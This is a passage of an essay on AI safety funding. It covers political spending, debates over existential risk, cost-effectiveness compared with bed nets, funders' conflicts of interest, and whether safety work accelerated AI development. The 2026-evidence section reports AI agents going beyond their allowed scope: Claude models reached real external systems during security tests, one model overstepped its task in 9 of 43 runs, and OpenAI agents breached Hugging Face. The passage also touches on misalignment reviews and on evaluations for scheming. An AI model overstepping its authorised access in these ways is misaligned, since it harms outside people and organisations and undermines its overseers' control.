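| Public First network | For stronger safeguards | $23.3 million | 14 races, to late October |
| Leading the Future network | Against stricter rules | $37.6 million | 50 races, to early December |

The first two rows may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. The network opposing stricter rules spent about $1.60 for every dollar the other network spent, though part of that gap exists because its figure covers the last weeks of the campaign. The $48 million is larger than Leading the Future's total, but it includes gifts from individuals. The table also leaves out Meta, which set up a $65 million fund for the midterms and later took back $25 million of it (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political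 Power Play Takes A Turn*).

Advocates who quote how much money the industry has raised make the gap look much wider. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs reported raising $80.8 million and spent less than half of that. Some of the difference between the two totals may have been pledges, or money held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

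"Safety money" and "industry money" also overlap. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's parent nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic employees personally gave about $3.2 million to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Critics suspect that the company wants rules that suit its business.

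The imbalance looks far larger in lobbying. The Counterfactual reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, a safety group, spent $310,000, a ratio of about 340 to one. But this compares a whole industry with one organisation. Companies also lobby about taxes, power supplies and government contracts, so the total doesn't show how much they spent opposing safety rules.

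### What political money buys

The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent more than half of its total supporting him, and he still lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future can therefore hardly claim to have kept the subject out of Congress, and Public First spent about $13 million on a race between two candidates who both supported AI safety.

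The industry did badly in November too. According to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. The PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry.

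Win rates are weak evidence of whether money changes votes. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) pointed out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Losses are just as hard to interpret. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, and they might have lost by more without the money.

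Experiments give a clearer answer because researchers can compare people a campaign reached with similar people it didn't. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied deep canvassing, in which volunteers have long, personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. Ten minutes of this shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd if opinions follow a bell curve. Briefer campaign contact has almost no effect on how people vote. The think tank head cites these results as a reason to meet officials repeatedly instead of expecting one meeting to change their minds.

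Political money can also work without swaying voters, if lawmakers fear that a rich opponent will target them. The cryptocurrency industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and Congress later passed a law on stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money). One safety donor told Curi that he gave because industry money might frighten candidates into silence. Countering that fear may take only enough money to show that a threatened politician will have support, and spending more than that would achieve less.

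Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a related argument about diminishing returns in *The Flood*. He distinguishes getting politicians to care about AI safety from getting them elected. He thinks a well-funded group can win over a few lawmakers with a message that suits them, but that more money after that mostly goes into election fights, where each side's spending provokes the other's. He would rather fund many groups that can each speak to a different part of the political spectrum.

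### Backlash and party politics

Leicht also warns that campaign spending can make politicians avoid AI. He describes congressional leaders encouraging members to take no position on it, because heavy spending on either side turns a local race into a fight about the technology. A small set of visibly connected funders is also easy for opponents to attack.

Public First doesn't favour one party as clearly as its totals suggest. By late October, it had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, but $13.2 million of the Democratic money went to Bores. Excluding him, it spent nearly three times as much on Republicans as on Democrats. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, is more openly partisan. Its director told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion on AI and that Democrats should step in boldly.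 Some Democrats complain that the group opposes members of their party and could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate.

This matters because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which usually requires support from both parties. The think tank head replies that AI policy is already partisan, so staying out of politics won't keep it neutral. That answers the argument for staying out, but donors could still make the division worse.

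Safety advocates also disagree about what to ask for. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would turn the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and give more money to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and one connected to Public First ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the bill, but he accepts that the groups' strategy was reasonable. They expected growing public concern to get them a better deal later. If they are wrong, their political strength will have helped to block real safety measures.

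### Laws that depend on research

Some laws can't work until researchers have built the tests those laws rely on. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would require developers to have advanced systems evaluated for scheming and loss of control before release. Such tests predict behaviour in use poorly, so if Congress passed the bill now, a dangerous system could pass its evaluation and reach the public with official approval.

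Even if the shortage is one of political will, researchers still have a good deal to do. The think tank head wants better ways to estimate risks under the European Union's code of practice for AI, so that regulators can hold companies to it. He also relies on experiments showing that models can behave dangerously, and uses one in all his presentations to policymakers. This research makes advocacy more effective, so cutting it to pay for more advocates could be self-defeating.

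Other rules need much less new science. Before researchers solve alignment, Congress could protect employees who reveal dangers, require companies to report serious incidents, and require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Donors who want these rules can reasonably put most of their money into drafting and lobbying, while those who want mandatory tests for loss of control also need to fund developing the tests.

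## The case that AI existential safety gets too much money and attention

Some critics of AI existential safety think its supporters exaggerate the danger. Others think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, or that the money would save more lives if it went to another cause.

### Why useful power need not lead to catastrophe

Many people who expect disaster reason that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with almost any goal will seek it and some will take it from humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this skips several steps, because an agent can find power useful without pursuing it, and can pursue some power without wanting enough to disempower everyone else for good. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could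 get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe holds only if AI systems have almost no such scruples.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will often have slightly wrong goals, but a system that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned without killing anyone. Researchers who fear more dangerous misalignment point to cases such as an agent trained to open chests with keys, which learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand much about human morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. He also examines mathematical theorems about power-seeking. The best known aims to show that most goals reward an agent for keeping its options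 open, but he thinks keeping options open falls well short of catastrophe.

If Thorstad is right, the leading arguments don't establish that AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power. But that wouldn't show that the danger is negligible, and spending on prevention can be justified without proof of disaster. The argument he examines has six steps, from the claim that powerful AI agents will become possible to the claim that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would still put the risk at about 1.6%.

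### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and institutions adopted them slowly. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so a system that misreads its instructions should fail at a small task before anyone trusts it with a large one. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would withdraw it long before it ran a factory. They think nobody can estimate the risk of extinction well enough to base policy on it, and they prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens.

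Other critics say that humanity would have many chances to stop a dangerous system, because it would need electricity, chips and probably an automated economy, all of which people control for now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that chances to stop a system after it is built are worth much, because a system far more capable than people could earn money and persuade people to help it. They see more promise in decisions made before anyone builds one. But a company or government can only use those earlier chances if somebody can tell that the next system is dangerous, and learning how to tell is one aim of safety research.

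Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with the people who worry most. In November 2025, they published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose risk judgements Gan used. Both sides agreed that today's AI is a normal technology, that a much stronger general AI arriving soon would not be, and that alignment is unsolved. They still disagree mainly about how soon such a system could arrive and how much warning people would get. If the system is decades away, much of the current spending is early, and some of it will concern the wrong kind of system.

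### What the 2026 evidence adds

Sceptics can cite a review by the testing organisation METR, which agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, and the reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

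This supports the view that the models of mid-2026 were not about to end civilisation. It is a weak argument for cutting the budget, because the risk was low due to the models' limited capabilities, which are growing quickly. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best tests of automated research no longer distinguish between models because the models do too well on them.

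There have also been small failures of control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

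A model that goes too far in solving a security puzzle is still very different from one that would try to rule the world, so Thorstad's central point still holds. But his conversation with GPT-4o now looks like weak evidence, because a model may explain correctly why it should not harm strangers and then harm them while working on a task. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people noticed these failures and corrected the test procedures, as one would expect with a normal technology. But Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

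### How low the probability would have to be

A sceptic who wants to show that the spending isn't worthwhile needs at least a rough estimate of how much it lowers the risk. The earlier calculation valued American lives at $10 million each, so $1 billion of safety work breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. If the money removes a thousandth of the risk, it breaks even at a risk of 0.03%. The lowest of AI researchers' median estimates, 5%, would have to be about 170 times too high for the spending to fail this test. If the money removes only one part in 100,000 of the risk, it breaks even at a risk of 2.9%, and the 5% estimate would fail the test if it were twice the true risk. A sceptic can therefore usually make a stronger case by doubting that the work is effective than by doubting that the danger is real.

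It is also hard to justify an extremely low probability. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk assessment only gives the probability of a disaster if its main argument is correct. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk at one in a million and is 95% sure of it. If the argument is wrong, the sceptic would put the risk at 2%. The overall probability is then

(0.95 × 0.000001) + (0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 0.1%,

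which is a thousand times higher than the argument's own answer. The same reasoning should lower very high estimates. Someone whose argument implies a 90% chance of extinction also has to allow for being wrong.

### Why a higher risk can make prevention less valuable

Advocates often multiply the probability of extinction by the value of a very long future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that these two parts of their case work against each other. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't have a long future even if it survives this one.

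In his simplest model, each century of human life has the value *v*, and the chance of extinction in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth. Someone who removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus everything expected after it. The gain is

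*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The starting level of risk cancels out, so cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth the same as cutting it from 2% to 1%. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries of life at today's value. The first three rows follow Thorstad's formulas. The last applies his model of a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls, to a case where it falls to 0.1% after one century.

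| Assumption | Risk of 20% this century | Risk of 0.2% this century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century has the same value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Same value, but the risk soon falls to 0.1% | 20 | 0.2 |

A higher risk makes prevention more valuable only in the last row. Many people in AI safety believe something like that row's scenario, because they expect the danger to pass once somebody has built a very capable system safely. Aschenbrenner's growth model also has a dangerous middle period. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a period is weak. The period's length also matters a great deal. If the 20% risk lasted for ten centuries, the 20 in the last row would drop to about 2.8.

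Thorstad names three common mistakes that further inflate the value of the far future. People count the risk over all time when their work can only affect a shorter period, ignore other dangers that might end humanity anyway, and neglect how populations change. These are good reasons to distrust claims that AI safety is worth trillions of times more than other causes, but they make little difference to the case based on people alive today. Even in the first row of the table, removing a tenth of the danger is worth ten years of life for all of humanity.

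### Present harms

The claim that existential risk is a distraction became common in 2023, when the subject reached the White House and Downing Street. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial from that year in which *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, saw warnings about existential risk as a diversion by people investing heavily in the technology. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

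AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, has since given a fuller version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to one way of setting priorities. They argue that if someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, no harm to people living now can ever count for as much. In their view, work on present and future harms could in theory support each other, but not while one side uses a method that always puts its own concern first.

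They also think the method favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, leaving governments unable to cooperate against a global threat, yet few people who worry about extinction study that path. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that showing such a bias would take empirical research. As evidence of where resources go, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They propose instead assessing how AI systems affect people's rights and investigating particular cases, such as safeguards against election misinformation that failed to protect regional candidates in Germany and Switzerland.

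The criticism is strong against arguments that depend on trillions of future lives. It does not apply to a donor who counts only people alive today, because their number is finite and a large enough benefit to health or rights can outweigh a small cut in the risk. But Loi and colleagues' complaint about false precision holds in both cases, because the probabilities are judgements rather than measured frequencies. Someone who thinks no benefit can justify violating a basic right may also reject the whole comparison, though the right to life is at stake on both sides.

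### Whether the distraction is real

Swoboda and colleagues set out explicit premises for the popular argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The premises are that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for later AI rather than today's.

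Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. The researchers accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased or abusive material from training data may help people now without reducing the risk of extinction. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they are not neutral.

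Their evidence also includes an earlier comparison of attention before and after the subject took off in spring 2023. Google searches for AI ethics and for several of its best-known advocates held steady or rose, and those advocates gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical model, interest in existential risk appeared to slightly reduce searches for copyright and slightly increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, but it had no clear effect for most topics. Organisations working on present harms were still getting large grants late that year, but a few months is too short for most foundations to change their plans. Attention to present harms might also have grown even more without the talk of extinction.

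Experiments can deal with that problem by showing different news to otherwise similar people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online with 10,800 participants in total. Some people read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about its immediate harms, some read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

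| Study (2024) | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them: up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact if they happened: down 0.42 on a 10-point scale |
| June | 4,800 in the US | Impact if they happened: up 0.11 on a 10-point scale, not significant |

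The headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale. The May result is the best evidence for a distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger June study. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the June figures runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

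These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants could rate one harm as serious without having to rate another lower. A foundation with $10 million or a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose, and nobody has run a comparable test on them. The evidence shows fairly well that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias and job losses. Whether money for existential safety comes at the expense of groups like AlgorithmWatch depends on what donors to existential safety would otherwise have funded.

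### Bed nets and safety grants

People who would rather fund global health can point to much better evidence. Researchers have tested insecticide-treated bed nets in randomised trials, and charities can count how many nets they deliver and check whether families use them. GiveWell has estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for such nets, saves a life for about every $5,500 donated. At that price, a $5 million grant would save about 900 lives.

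Any similar figure for a $5 million safety grant depends on guesses. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 5%, that the field's $1 billion a year removes 1% of that risk, and that the next dollar does a third as much good as the average one. In expectation, the grant would save about 6,900 of the 8.3 billion people alive today, over seven times as many as the nets. If the $1 billion removes only 0.01% of the risk, the grant would save about 69 people, and the nets would save 13 times as many. Informed people might defend either guess.

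Spending $1 billion on bed nets would save about 180,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, $1 billion of safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by 22 in a million, or 0.0022 percentage points, to match that. This is about 75 times the reduction needed to pass the US government's kind of test, because bed nets save a life for far less than the test's $10 million.

| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Risk needed to pass the US test | Risk needed to match bed nets |
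|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 22% |
| 0.001% | 2.9% | Impossible |

A government can therefore have good reason to spend more on AI safety while a private donor has good reason to give to malaria charities instead. If the risk is 5%, safety work is a better use of money than bed nets only if $1 billion removes at least 1/2,300 of that risk.

Two adjustments to the bar for safety work roughly cancel each other out. The first is to count years of life instead of lives. Bed nets mostly save young children, who might have 60 years ahead of them, while the average person alive today has perhaps 45, so this raises the bar by about a third. The second is to account for the cost of saving a life rising as GiveWell's programmes receive more money. If it rises in line with GiveWell's recent cut in its threshold, the bar falls by a quarter.

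The quality of the evidence matters more than either adjustment. A donor who picks the highest of many guesses will tend to get one that is too high, whereas trials limit how wrong the estimate for bed nets can be. Some donors would discount the safety estimate heavily for this reason. Supporters of AI safety usually reply that preventing extinction also protects everyone who would live later. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that this probably adds less than they think. The measurable effects of programmes in fields such as global health fade within years or decades, and the essay argues that the same is likely for work against extinction.

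Funding only what trials have tested would also exclude most research, including the research that produced bed nets. Coefficient Giving's global health grant for a lead-paint scanner relied on guessed probabilities too. But Coefficient could later find out whether regulators had approved the scanner and whether anyone used it, while a safety funder may never learn whether a grant prevented anything.

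### How far donors and career advisers have moved

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, gave much more to both AI safety and global health in 2026 because its donors had more to give. It did not simply move money from one cause to the other, but each extra dollar could have gone to either.

Much of the new money comes from people who grew rich through AI. If it didn't go to AI safety, some of it would stay in shares or go to universities and hospitals rather than malaria charities. The argument for funding global health instead is strongest for a donor who already cares about the world's poorest people and is thinking of switching to AI safety.

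Career advice has shifted further toward AI safety than funding has. 80,000 Hours used to present AI as one of several leading causes, but in March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. Its advice reaches ambitious graduates who might otherwise start a malaria charity or work on vaccines. The field can't use most of them as researchers for now, since fellowships already reject the great majority of applicants. An adviser who counts only the value of a successful safety career will overstate what the next applicant can expect to achieve. Applicants who are unlikely to find a post may well save more lives in global health.

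## The case that safety funding distorts debate or speeds up AI

Some critics think AI safety funding does harm beyond any waste of money that could have done good elsewhere. They say it manufactures agreement about the danger of AI, compromises the people meant to check AI companies, and has sped up the technology it was supposed to make safe.

### A map of the money

In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, published a map of the organisations that warn about existential risk from AI and their donors. She put their total funding at $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving. Her figure in late 2025 was just over $1 billion, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

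The new total mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projected commitments, so it may include some money twice, as Manifund's list does. It also covers several years, and is about five times what donors gave in 2025 and one and a half times what Manifund expected them to give in 2026. At the rate safety nonprofits probably spent in 2026, it would last them nearly three years.

Even so, Weiss-Blatt is roughly right about the scale and the concentration. 80,000 Hours, which supports the field, put all giving up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient provided 72% of donations in 2025, almost exactly the share she gives, and was expected to provide 54% in 2026. These figures leave out governments and investors. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that about $268 million of venture capital has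 gone into safety start-ups. Coefficient's rapid growth since then may have put philanthropy back ahead.

### What agreement is worth when one donor pays for it

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

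China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much safety donors spend in each. To support his claim, Sacks would have to show that distrust rose with the spending, or that people trust AI more in similar countries where donors spend little. What Americans fear also counts against him. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the extinction that rich donors talk about. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. If the donors' spending had shaped public opinion, people would presumably be more worried about extinction.

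Donors do pay for persuasion, however. A nonprofit close to the safety movement is spending $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Some of the field's best-known arguments also came from staff at its largest funder, Open Philanthropy. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), describes a team that investigated the beliefs behind the funder's priorities. An early summary of those beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Team members wrote influential reports on when powerful AI might arrive and why it might seek power, and published their reasoning so that people who didn't trust the funder could check it.

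Agreement among many groups is weaker evidence when their funding comes from the same few sources. Suppose ten groups warn of a danger, and each was twice as likely to do so if the danger is real as if it isn't. If they reached their views independently, someone who thought there was a 5% chance the danger was real should raise that to about 98%. If all ten are repeating their funder's opinion, their warnings count as one, and the estimate should rise only to about 10%. If the funder would have paid for the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 5%. Even then, the shared funding is no reason to go below 5%.

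The survey of AI researchers has less of this problem. McAleese estimates that the whole safety field had about 400 people in 2022, so most of the 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023 cannot have worked in it. Sacks's side also has financial interests. *The Nerd Reich's Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* quotes a press report that his work in government put companies such as Nvidia in line for as much as $200 billion in new sales. Leading the Future, the political network that opposes stricter rules, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The source of a claim's funding is a reason to check the claim, but people still have to judge the argument itself.

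### Funders with shares in AI companies

Several of the field's main donors invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Macroscopic invested in that round and the next, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Macroscopic Ventures*.

Dustin Moskovitz's stake is harder to estimate. Longterm Wiki estimates that he held between 0.8% and 2.5% of Anthropic in January 2026, then worth $3–9 billion, and that he had moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle the previous November. The critic Bass (2026) claims that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, owns more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, up from $500 million in early 2025. The two accounts date the $500 million differently. If the shares were worth that much in late 2025, when Anthropic was worth roughly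 $350 billion, they would have been worth about $2 billion when the company listed.

If Bass's figure is right, a critical report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would cost Good Ventures $77 million, about twice the $36.6 million that Coefficient granted Redwood Research in November 2025 (TNW, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, 2026). The foundation would have given that money away, so nobody would be personally poorer, but a funder may care as much about its future grants as about personal wealth.

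The conflict of interest could also make a reviewer too harsh on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had breached Hugging Face. Alexander Berger of Coefficient said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and defends paying for such work on the grounds that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

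Critics disagree about how the money affects debate. Bass thinks it pays for exaggerated warnings that help Anthropic shape regulation in its favour. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Both could be partly right if donors favoured groups that call AI dangerous but propose remedies Anthropic would accept. Elmore's case can't settle this, since a funder might also reject a campaign to pause AI because it expects the campaign to fail.

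There appears to be no documented case of a funder's shares changing what a grantee concluded. Some grantees have criticised the company their funders invested in. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which has downgraded Anthropic three times, although it still rates the company above all its rivals. METR found Anthropic's risk report far from adequate. Transformer, which reported many of these conflicts, gets most of its money from Coefficient. But such influence would rarely leave a record. For example, a researcher who expects a funder to dislike a project may never propose it.

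### The safeguards

The rules on outside money vary widely. The table gives those that Transformer and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describe.

| Organisation | Rule |
|---|---|
| METR | Takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from AI companies' employees |
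| SaferAI | No published conflict-of-interest policy |

METR's rule contradicts Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but it doesn't remove every tie. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre which hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. That may be the more serious weakness, because even a reviewer with no financial conflict would depend on the company's permission.

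In October 2026, Coefficient adopted a policy of immediately donating any shares it receives from investing in AI or biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation announced the policy in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Because a malaria charity has no say in AI policy, this removes the conflict of interest for those shares. But the policy apparently doesn't cover the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought himself.

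The problem will grow if Anthropic's employees become major donors. The company's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Karnofsky himself links the company to the field's funders, since he co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. Reviewers could reduce their dependence by raising money from many donors, or a government could pay for reviews through a levy on all developers.

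### Whether safety money speeded up the race

Donors and researchers who feared AI helped build two of the companies now racing to develop it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI as part of a deal that put Karnofsky on its board. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. They thought the world would be safer if people who took the danger seriously were among the leading developers.

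Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team, left partly because of doubts about that theory. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the company first questioned whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to copy.

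Zarkesh also argues that even sincere people at Anthropic would have an incentive to distrust its rivals. Anthropic justifies staying ahead largely by this distrust, so the more its staff trust those rivals, the harder it becomes to defend their own work. This could make them too suspicious to agree on a common slowdown. Zarkesh sees a sign that more trust might be justified in OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded measurements of how well its models predict text, with no assurance that others would do the same. OpenAI may also have thought a slowdown based on those measurements would suit it.

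Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when he resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026: *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff. But Samuel Marks, who still leads a safety team at Anthropic, also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If every company reasons this way, each speeds up the others.

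Defenders reply that the race would have happened anyway and that a safety-minded company changes how the whole industry behaves. Zarkesh concedes much of the second point. Anthropic has set precedents for transparency and published useful alignment research. More recently, it has given outside evaluators a place inside the company, delayed a major training run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

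Whether Anthropic makes the world safer on balance depends on how much earlier dangerous AI will arrive because of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and each extra month of preparation would lower it by 0.2 percentage points. If Anthropic's example makes the industry a tenth safer, it lowers the risk by 1 point, as much as five more months of preparation would. Anthropic then makes the world safer only if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than five months. Nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic, including former staff who know how the company made its decisions.

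### Safety techniques that improve products

Safety research can also speed up AI by making products better. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success drew heavy investment into the industry. The usual reply is that companies wanted helpful chatbots and would soon have developed something similar. That is plausible, but even a year or two of delay would have given safety researchers more time.

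In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, examined how often safety tests simply measure general ability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted sum of results on 12 general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, and the score captured about 71% of it. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on common safety tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

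| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger systems | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
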